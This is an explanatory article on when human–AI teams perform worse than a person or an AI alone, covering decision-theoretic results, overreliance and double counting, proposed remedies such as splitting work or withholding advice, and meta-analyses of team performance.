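# When AI assistance makes the combined human and machine team worse

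## What it means for a person and an AI to do worse together

Researchers call it a human–AI team when an AI system produces an output, such as a probability of disease, a recommended answer or a draft, and a person then makes the final decision or finishes the product. Organisations often prefer this arrangement to full automation because a human keeps control, and because a person and a machine that make different mistakes could in principle correct each other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In some experiments, the team has done worse than even the person alone.

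In theory, neither loss should happen. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent, meaning one whose choices fit a single consistent set of probabilities and values, always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The reason is that a person who has received advice can still do whatever she would have done without it. She can also copy the advice every time, which guarantees her the AI's own score.

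Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into an accounting identity:

change in decision quality = v(A | H) − behavioural penalty

The term v(A | H) is the value of the AI's information A to someone who already holds the human information H and uses both as well as possible. It cannot be negative. The penalty is what the person loses by using the two imperfectly, and assistance does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds v(A | H). *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proves a companion result for yes/no decisions. In its model, a person who weighs the AI's evidence correctly never scores below what she or the AI would have scored alone, and she beats both when each holds some evidence that the other lacks. If a team in this model scores below what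 the person or the AI would have scored alone, the person's behaviour must be the cause.

To use the AI's advice correctly, a person has to know how reliable the AI is and how much of its evidence she already has. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) therefore state the guarantee only for decision-makers with correct beliefs. They leave open whether the radiologists they studied reason badly or reason well from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

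The other way to resolve the puzzle is to note that Good's theorem concerns only free evidence. On the received view, which Wheeler calls "lore" in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, apparent exceptions to the theorem conceal some cost of learning. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) works out one such cost. Its decision-maker is fully rational, but after hearing the AI she must spend time or effort to learn anything more. In the paper's example, a patient is in one of three states: low-risk, where treatment helps a little; contraindicated, where it does harm; or severe, where it helps a lot. Without the AI, the clinician finds diagnostic tests worth running. The AI's signal can shift her belief so far that she stops testing, even though the tests would have improved her decision more than the signal did. Stopping is the right choice for the clinician, who has to put in the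 time or effort, but the treatment decisions still get worse on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that this mechanism cannot operate when the world has only two possible states, such as disease present or absent, whatever actions are available. If a team does worse than the person alone on a yes/no question, there must therefore be another explanation, at least under the kind of information cost they assume.

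### Three scores and two kinds of loss

To show that a team did worse, an experimenter needs scores on comparable cases for the person alone, the AI alone, and the team. *Augmentation* means that the team beats the person alone. *Synergy*, which many authors call complementarity, means that the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. *Negative complementarity* means that the team scores below the better of the two. It includes *impairment*, where the team scores below the person alone, and a *shortfall against the AI*, where the team scores below the AI alone. A team can show both, or it can fall short of the AI while still improving on the person.

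The right baseline for judging a team depends on what else the organisation could do. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation, where the team beats the person alone, is a sensible goal when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, since the realistic alternative is then a person with no help. Where the AI could act alone, most people expect the team to beat both the person and the AI, because otherwise the organisation could simply use the better of the two. Removing the AI fixes impairment, where the team does worse than the person alone, but it lowers performance if the team beats the person and only trails the AI.

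### Two invented teams

Suppose a person answers 100 yes/no questions alone and then, with no memory of the first round, answers them again after seeing an AI's answers. The table gives the number of right answers for two such teams, one with a strong AI and one with a weak AI. The last column gives the score of an imaginary perfect chooser, who sees both answers and picks the right one whenever there is one.

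| Cases | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI: the 80 cases it gets right | 60 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Strong AI: the 20 cases it gets wrong | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| **Strong AI: all 100** | **70** | **80** | **76** | **90** |
| Weak AI: the 60 cases it gets right | 50 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| Weak AI: the 40 cases it gets wrong | 25 | 0 | 15 | 25 |
| **Weak AI: all 100** | **75** | **60** | **71** | **85** |

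With the strong AI, the team scores 76. This is augmentation because the person alone scores 70, but it is also a shortfall because the AI alone scores 80. With the weak AI, the team scores 71, which is well above the AI alone but counts as impairment because it is four points below the person alone.

The totals hide how each result came about. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the rise in the person's accuracy on those cases, and l the fall in her accuracy on the others. Then

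change from assistance = p × g − (1 − p) × l

With the strong AI, this is 0.80 × 15 − 0.20 × 30, a gain of 6 points. With the weak AI, it is 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 25, a loss of 4 points. In both teams, the person does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, so whether the total is a gain or a loss depends largely on how many cases of each kind are in the test.

The split between cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong matters most when the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. The strong AI's totals show a six-point improvement, but on the 20 cases that AI gets wrong, the person gets 10 right unaided and only 4 when she sees its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports a similar pattern in real experiments. Explanations of the AI's suggestions raised team accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong. The net improvement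 was minimal, so an average over all cases would have suggested that explanations had almost no effect.

### What a perfect chooser would score

With the strong AI, the perfect chooser reaches 90 by getting the 80 cases the AI gets right plus the 10 that only the person gets right. With the weak AI, it reaches 60 plus 25, or 85. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses this kind of case-by-case oracle as a benchmark and shows that no rule that always selects one of the two answers can beat it. Matching the oracle takes hindsight, however. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more attainable benchmark, the score of a rational chooser who sees the case and both answers and knows the odds but not the truth. On average, such a chooser never does worse than the better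 party alone, and how much better she does depends on how much the case reveals about who is likely to be right.

The AI affects the team's results mostly when it and the person disagree. If we assume that the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, she and the strong AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them. She adopts its answer in 12 of those 20, and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. She therefore follows the AI 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong, and following it in a random 60% of disagreements would have worked as well, on average, as using her judgement.

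The person and the weak AI disagree on 35 cases, and the AI is right in only 10. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, since she follows right advice 60% of the time (6 of 10) and wrong advice 40% of the time (10 of 25). That is not enough to prevent impairment, because she has two and a half times as many chances to be misled as to be corrected. To gain from this AI, she would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to follow it when it is right as when it is wrong.

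Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give the general condition for synergy. They sort cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right or wrong. If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share, there is synergy if and only if the person is right more than half the time when she sticks to her own answer against the AI, and the AI is right more than half the time when she switches to its answer. The team with the strong AI fails the first condition, because the person sticks to her answer 12 times and is right 4 times. The team with the weak AI fails the second, because she switches 16 times and the AI is right 6 times.

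One of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-analysed follows much the same pattern as the strong-AI example. Radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated AI. They scored 76% alone, the AI scored 80%, and the team scored 77%. A perfect chooser between their answers would have scored about 95%. On the 306 judgements where the AI was wrong, the radiologists were right 223 times before seeing its answer and 203 times after.

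The errors behind that result differ from those in the invented case. The radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. In 284 judgements they started out wrong while the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in only 46. These counts suggest that the radiologists mostly left good advice unused. The procedure may have encouraged this, since they had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. This is a simpler explanation than the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI wears down the human's willingness to correct it. The team did at least as well as the unaided clinicians in all seven studies, and in three it beat both the clinicians and the AI.

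### Overreliance, underreliance and double counting

Overreliance, or automation bias, means following the AI when it is wrong, or giving its advice more weight than it deserves. Vaccaro and colleagues describe people who treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for further information. In the weak-AI example, the person switches to the AI's answer in 16 of 35 disagreements, although the AI is right in only 10 of them.

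Underreliance, or automation neglect, is giving the AI's advice less weight than it deserves. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, a person whose only mistake is to underweight the AI still does better with it than without it. Underreliance alone can therefore make a team perform worse than the AI would by itself, but not worse than the person would.

The two labels are easy to misapply, as Guo and colleagues complain. When a team beats the person and loses to the AI, the natural reading is that the person relied on the AI too little. Researchers who then go through the individual errors often find that most of them consist of accepting bad advice, which looks like too much reliance. The strong-AI team shows both. Of its 24 errors, 16 repeat a mistake by the AI. Yet the person followed the AI in only 18 of the 30 disagreements, whereas a rational chooser with no clue about who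 was right would have followed it in all 30, and one who always knew would have followed it in 20. By either standard she relied on it too seldom. (In 10 of those 16 errors she was wrong on her own as well, so there was no right answer to choose.)

Guo and colleagues clear up the confusion by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. The team with the strong AI gets 76 answers right, 14 fewer than the perfect chooser's 90. It loses 2 of those 14 because the person follows the AI too rarely, and the other 12 because she follows it on the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more would still help, since copying it every time would raise her score from 76 to 80, but to get past 80 she has to recognize which cases to follow it on.

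Double counting means treating the same evidence as if it came from two independent sources. A radiologist and an algorithm that read the same X-ray may both be reacting to the same shadow, and the radiologist may take the algorithm's agreement as independent evidence. Suppose the disease is as likely as not before anyone looks, and the shadow makes the odds three to one, a probability of 75%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at nine to one, or 90%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 80%, she treats a patient she should have left untreated. Economists call this error correlation neglect, and Kong and colleagues show that it can make the team less accurate than the person alone. The size of the risk depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds.

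### Worse by which measure

These scores count right answers, but some errors can do more harm than others. Suppose the strong AI's 20 errors were on the 20 most dangerous cases. The unaided person scores 70 overall and gets 10 of those cases right, while the team scores 76 and gets only 4 of them right. A hospital would then have good reason to prefer the unaided person. Agarwal and colleagues account for this in their model by weighting missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

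Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, add that the usual test of synergy is purely relative. A person and an AI that both perform badly can pass it by performing slightly better together. A gain in the average can also conceal a loss for one group of patients or applicants, and a team may need long deliberation and constant monitoring to gain its extra accuracy. By contrast, the clinician in the model by Chen and colleagues makes worse decisions but avoids the effort of testing, so whether she is worse off depends on whether that effort is counted.

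How a team can do worse also depends on the kind of work. A programmer with an assistant could finish later than she would have alone, or finish sooner with less secure code. A writer could produce better stories that resemble everyone else's. In open-ended work, the perfect chooser is also a weaker ceiling, because the person can arrive at something that neither she nor the AI would have produced separately, which may be better or worse than both. A claim that a team did worse is therefore incomplete without the measure that got worse and the score used for comparison.

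## Four views of the cause and the remedy

Researchers disagree about what to change when AI advice makes decisions worse. Some would stop putting a person and an AI on the same case. Some would teach people to use advice better, and some would have the assistant stay silent on selected cases. A fourth group doubts that the losses matter as much as the averages suggest. These positions overlap. The economist Alex Moehring, for instance, co-wrote two papers that favour dividing the work, but also recommends training people to use advice.

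### Split the work

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their experiment with professional radiologists that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". Most cases would go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

They argue against showing the radiologist the AI's prediction, both when the AI is confident that a disease is absent and when it is unsure. When it is confident, its prediction improves her judgement, but she gives it too little weight, so the AI alone is more accurate. She also takes about as long with the prediction as without it, so involving her costs money and lowers accuracy. When the AI is unsure, double counting makes her judgement worse, so those cases should go to the radiologist alone.

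Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give a general rule for the confident cases, using fact-checking as their example. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and suppose the AI is calibrated, so statements it rates at 95% are true 95% of the time. Acting on the rating alone is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees the rating x classifies the statement correctly. Wherever V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), leaving the decision to the person lowers accuracy. For example, if people who see a rating of 95% were right 88% of the time, leaving the decision to them would produce seven fewer right answers per hundred such statements.

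Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol extend the idea from single cases to the whole workflow. They call it *role separation*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a summary of their 2025 editorial from the Radiological Society of North America, they describe three arrangements:

- In the AI-first model, the AI does the opening part of the job, such as gathering the clinical background from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
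- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol prefer case allocation, in which an AI might clear the normal scans or a hospital might allocate cases by risk or complexity. They argue, in passages quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, that merging two judgements into one process invites both automation neglect and automation bias. A hospital could also switch between workflows. They give the example of a trauma centre that works AI-first on chest X-rays overnight and doctor-first when it teaches residents.

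These arrangements separate the radiologist and the AI to different degrees. The radiologist avoids having to weigh the AI's advice only when one of them handles the whole case. A radiologist who starts from an AI's summary of the records still depends on what the summary includes, and a radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report still has to check it. Rajpurkar and Topol also think that AI must get much better at handling clinical context before hospitals can use the AI-first model widely.

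*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, goes much further. The former White House health policy adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors expect AI alone to beat both physicians and physician–AI teams at the cognitive parts of medicine, from taking a history to managing chronic disease. They argue that once the AI is consistently better than the physician, a human who is there to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. On yes/no questions, that can happen only if the human is wrong more often than right when overruling the AI.

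Splitting the work is the best policy only if people's mistakes are hard to correct. Agarwal and colleagues state this condition themselves, and they calculate that radiologists who combined the evidence properly should see the AI's prediction in many more cases. The policy also needs a signal that can sort the cases before anyone decides them. The AI's confidence can serve as this signal if it is calibrated. Finally, the law and the organisation must allow the AI to decide some cases alone.

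### Repair the use of advice

Research on automation bias is much older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces it to aviation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley that treats overreliance (*misuse*) and underreliance (*disuse*) as opposite failures. In this tradition, the machine's information is useful, and the remedy is to match people's reliance to what the machine can do.

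Reliance is an action, so it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. A clinician who is short of time, for example, may follow an AI she distrusts. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how accurate a person thinks the AI is, how accurate she thinks she is, and what she stands to gain or lose. Each factor suggests a different remedy. The AI could express its uncertainty, the person could get feedback on her own record, and an employer could hold her responsible for accuracy. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reports that holding people responsible for accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations.

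The right remedy depends on the mistake people are making. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the radiologists mainly undervalued the AI, whereas the fact-checkers mainly overrated their own knowledge. Telling the fact-checkers how good the AI is would therefore have helped them little.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who has worked with AI since the 1980s, believes that humans and AI do better together because they have different kinds of intelligence. He told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that the recent studies in which AI alone beat AI plus experts show a need to train clinicians. Rajpurkar draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence in the same article.

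Other researchers focus on the interface. Explanations can make wrong answers as convincing as right ones, so researchers now claim less for them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to a source that the reader can open in seconds may meet that condition when a fluent paragraph of reasoning does not. Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, uses an interface that makes people think analytically, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's.

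Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, first ask whether there is anything to repair. Their measure is close to v(A | H), the value of the AI's information to someone who already holds the person's, but researchers can calculate it from recorded decisions and outcomes. Let R(D) be a rational chooser's average payoff when she sees only the person's decisions D, and R(D ∪ V) her payoff when she also sees some further information V, such as the AI's predictions. Then

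unused value of the information = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

If the radiologist and the AI rely on the same shadow, and her decisions already reflect it fully, the difference is close to zero however accurate the AI is. Training her to use its predictions would then help only by stopping her from counting the shadow twice. If the difference is large, an explanation can direct her to the features of the case that contain the information she missed. Moehring proposes applying the same idea to the AI itself, by training it on information that people do not already use. He accepts in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that such an AI might be slightly weaker on its own.

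For any of this to work, people must get better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that makes people more cautious about all advice would not have helped the invented team with the strong AI, because most of its shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong cases. Two reviews give reason to doubt that interventions can teach this skill reliably. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) highlights an experiment in which warnings and added friction reduced overreliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes mixed results, with several interventions neutral or harmful.

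### Make the assistant hold back

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, ask when an AI should give advice at all, whereas most research on AI advice is about what the AI should recommend or how to present it. A person who is free to overrule an AI is in effect supervising it, and Noti and Chen argue that people do this badly. They would have the software decide when to give advice.

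Noti and Chen use the example of predicting whether a defendant will break the terms of release before trial. The decision-maker first makes her own estimate. A second program then uses the case details, her estimate and the AI's estimate to decide whether to display the AI's estimate, and does so only if that is likely to improve hers. Otherwise her first answer stands. To justify the design, Noti and Chen cite data from an earlier experiment in which the advice was always displayed. People's first estimates were closer to the truth than the AI's in 36% of predictions, and seeing the AI's estimate made about a third of those worse. Noti and Chen also suspect that people learn to ignore advice that is always displayed.

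Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also take the expert's time into account. Advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the expert, and contradictions take time to resolve. Suppose an AI contradicts a doctor on 100 yes/no questions and is right on 70 of them. If she accepts half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, she makes 35 corrections and 15 new errors, a net gain of 20 right answers. If she accepts a tenth of each, the net gain is only 4, and she still has to consider all 100 contradictions.

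An assistant may therefore have reason to withhold even good advice. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), an earlier account of the method, describes a system that stays silent when it estimates that its advice has less than a 50% chance of being accepted. Wolczynski and colleagues want to fit the adviser to each expert, which requires data on where she errs, how confident she is, and how she responds to contradiction. A model that is less accurate overall can still be a better adviser for her if it does well on the kinds of cases she tends to get wrong.

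Unlike splitting the work, this approach leaves every decision with a person, so organisations that are not allowed to automate decisions can use it. It depends on past behaviour being a good guide to future behaviour, and on being able to predict harm before the correct answer is known. It is better suited to preventing impairment than to closing a shortfall against the AI, because withholding advice can protect a person's right answer but cannot make her follow good advice when she gets it.

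### The losses are overstated

This position combines an argument about which decisions may be automated with an argument about the quality of the evidence. No single author defends the whole position.

Medical associations make much of the first argument. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should not replace a physician's decision. On this view, augmentation is the test that matters wherever a person must decide, and teams pass it on average. Even Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who favour automating the cases where the AI is confident, find that when people must make every decision, showing them the AI's rating is better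 than hiding it.

This answers the complaint that teams perform worse than the AI alone. It does not apply where a team does worse than the unaided person, and it assumes that a human must make the decision, a rule that Emanuel and his co-authors want to reconsider.

The second argument is that many of the results come from artificial tasks. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes this argument against the JAMA essay. He writes that many of the studies behind claims of AI superiority measure single steps such as choosing a test, often with simulated patients, and that doing well on these steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. His objection applies equally to experiments in which teams do well. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment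 plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

The tools have changed too. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw predictions from an image classifier published in 2019, and the fact-checkers saw ratings from GPT-4o, a leading model of mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their advice holds for generative AI. Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that builds systems that look for many conditions at once, told Orenstein that such systems might change the relationship completely. But newer tools support the fourth position only if they improve the team's performance as well as the AI's. If the AI improves while people keep overruling it in the same way, the team falls further behind the AI working alone.

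### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about which comparison matters. Wolczynski and colleagues compare an assistant with the person alone, while Emanuel and his co-authors compare the team with the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues consider neither score decisive. Such scores can be calculated only once the right answers are known, so a doctor treating a patient cannot tell from them whether to believe the AI. Nobody knows how well the scores hold after the system is updated, either. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of synergy as one of several signs that a way of working is reliable.

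Another question is whether people have information that the AI lacks. If the AI has everything a person knows and uses it at least as well, the person can only add errors. Radiologists diagnosed better with the patient's clinical history, which the AI in that experiment did not have. But Agarwal and colleagues attribute the AI's lack of that history to logistics and privacy law, both of which can change. Better models may also reduce what people add. In the fact-checking task, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, would still leave a substantial share of statements to people, but with almost no gain in accuracy over full automation.

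Noti and Chen think people mostly cannot notice the AI's errors, while advocates of training need them to learn to do so. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, raises a difficulty that training would not remove. When an AI is nearly always right, careful checking rarely finds anything, so workers put less effort into it, and paying them enough to keep checking becomes expensive. In the discussion that Wharton Human AI Research summarises, he recommends that workers instead learn which kinds of task the AI handles reliably. A radiologist who knew this could choose to leave some diseases to the AI, without having to catch its mistakes one by one.

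It is also unclear whether the losses fade with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have been learning or growing complacent, and agreement rates cannot distinguish the two because they do not show who was right. Long use may also weaken the person's own skills, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect. The team would then beat the unaided person more easily without any benefit to patients.

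The last dispute is over whether anyone can predict harm case by case. A rule that splits the work can use the AI's confidence before a person has looked at the case, which saves labour. Noti and Chen's design also uses the person's first answer, which gives the system more information but requires her to work on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky warn that people may exaggerate their first answers once a system acts on them. Splitting the work can also change behaviour. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already cleared the easy scans may expect more disease in the rest, so her past decisions would not reliably predict her future ones. If none of these signals predicts harm well enough, an organisation has to choose one arrangement for all its cases, and if it chooses assistance, it has to rely on people learning to use the advice.

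## How often the team loses in pooled experiments

An organisation that has to choose one arrangement for all its cases needs to know how teams perform on average. Two meta-analyses estimate this by combining the results of many experiments. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI only, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images.

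The experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so the researchers convert every result to a common unit called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. When a lower number is better, as with completion time, the researchers flip the sign so that a positive g always means the team did better than the baseline. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

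In the invented team with the strong AI, the person scores 70 alone, the AI 80 and the team 76. If people's scores typically vary by 10 points, g is about +0.6 against the person and −0.4 against the AI. If they vary by only 5 points, the same scores give +1.2 and −0.8. An organisation therefore cannot use a pooled g to predict how many more right answers it will get.

### Experiments mostly from before generative AI

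The 2024 analysis includes 370 effects from 106 experiments. An effect is one comparison on one measure, so an experiment with several conditions contributes several effects. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, teams did better than the person alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

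Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that a person alone or an AI alone would have been better than a team, but this holds only for someone who knows in advance which of the two is better. Teams beat the worse of the two by 1.14, so choosing the wrong one would have given much worse results than using the team. Giving every task to the AI would not have helped either, because teams scored 0.30 above the AI alone, though that difference is not statistically significant (−0.03 to 0.62).

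The result depends heavily on who was stronger. In the 249 effects where the AI alone beat the person alone, the team scored −0.54 against the better of the two. In the 121 where the person was stronger, it scored +0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*:

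| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 25 online workers for each condition and gave each worker 30 cases. The AI was simulated with prepared answers. It was right on 22 of the cases, but the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. Some participants worked alone and some saw the AI's answers. Others also saw a warning on the ten cases of a type the AI was bad at, for example that it was only 20% accurate on reviews with many exclamation marks.

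The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the people who saw these warnings. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better than unaided people on either task. They did significantly worse than unaided people on two similar woodpeckers, which the AI usually confused, but the average over all the birds did not show this.

A third task in the same study also fits the explanation poorly. People classified satellite images with about 90% accuracy on their own, compared with 73% for the AI, yet the AI's help made no significant difference, with or without warnings. Cabrera and colleagues think there was little room for improvement, and that people this accurate could spot the AI's errors unprompted.

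In the hotel-review task, people could have beaten the AI without being good at spotting fakes. A participant could have copied the AI's answer on the 20 cases without a warning, where it was right 19 times, and reversed its answer on the ten cases with a warning, where it was wrong seven times. That would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. The warnings raised accuracy mainly because people followed the AI more often on the 20 cases without a warning. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to overrule it.

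A simpler explanation for the overall pattern is that people give the AI too little weight. Someone who mostly keeps her own answers will score close to what she would have scored alone. If she is stronger than the AI, a little good advice is enough to put the team ahead of either alone, but if she is weaker, the team falls well short of the AI. The pooled scores fit this explanation as well as they fit the one about judgement.

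### Why creative work looked better

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results differed by kind of task. In decision tasks, where people choose among options or give a number, teams scored −0.27 against the better of the person or the AI alone. In creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text, they scored +0.19. The creation estimate comes from only 34 effects and does not differ significantly from zero (−0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. The researchers hypothesize that even creative work contains a lot of routine production, which an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

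The advantage of creation tasks could also come partly from the person being better than the AI. In those tasks, teams beat the person by 0.52 and the AI by 1.07, so the AI was usually the weaker of the two. In the decision tasks, teams beat the person by 0.65 and the AI by only 0.22, so the AI was usually the stronger.

The same problem affects the trend over time. The team's score against the better of the person and the AI rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues call a possible sign of progress. But over the same years the team went from 0.21 below the AI alone to 0.67 above it, while its lead over the person alone grew only from 0.64 to 0.81. The later experiments may simply have used weaker AIs or tasks that were harder for AI.

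### Generative AI, with AI agents doing the review

MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that Malone named text, images, music and video among the most promising areas for human–AI teams. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues gives a first indication of whether generative AI has changed how well these teams perform. It includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers, very few of which were in the earlier analysis.

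| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Experiments behind that figure | 106 | 451 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind that figure | 106 | 54 |
| Team against the better of the two, without outliers | −0.25 | −0.20 |

The shortfall persists with generative AI, but the table does not show that generative AI has made it worse. The older and newer estimates have overlapping confidence intervals (−0.52 to −0.18 for the newer one), and without outliers the newer estimate is slightly closer to zero. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come with a score for the AI alone, so the update's two averages describe largely different sets of experiments. The researchers warn that the few experiments that tested the AI alone may be unusual.

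AI agents did almost all the work of the review. They started with 1,759 papers found through database searches and earlier reviews, then followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495 records. A screening agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent read the full texts, accepted 420 papers, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. The pipeline reruns on a schedule, so the public figures change as new papers appear.

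The researchers themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. An auditing agent, built on a model from a different company, also reviewed 30 papers per stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size among the extracted figures. That is encouraging, but finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in about one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that models from different companies may make similar mistakes, which such an audit would miss.

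The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

### What a negative synergy score usually means

In the 2024 data, teams that scored below the better of the two had usually still helped the person. Where the AI was stronger, teams fell 0.54 short of it but beat the person by 0.74. Where the person was stronger, the person is the baseline for both measures, and the average was positive. The negative overall score of −0.23 therefore comes from teams that fell short of a stronger AI. (Taking the better of two imprecisely measured scores as the baseline also pushes the result down somewhat.)

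The 2024 paper's wording changed because of this distinction. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objected to the term "weak synergy", which the researchers had used for results such as a team beating the person alone. The referee wrote that if a stronger AI is merely improving a weaker person's performance, the same could be said of Google or Word. The researchers switched to "augmentation". Another referee objected that a single synergy score hides the difference between cases where the person is stronger and cases where the AI is, so the researchers added separate estimates for the two.

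The team can lose in particular experiments even when it gains on average. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that the variance of the true effects is 0.40 when the team is compared with the person alone and 1.19 when it is compared with the better of the person and the machine. If the effects follow a bell curve, the team does worse than the person alone in about 16% of them and worse than the better of the two in about 58%. By these estimates, in roughly a quarter of the cases where the team does worse than the better of the two, it also does worse than the person alone. The bell curve is an assumption, but the 58% is close to a direct count for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 175 of 315 effects (56%) were negative against the better of the two.

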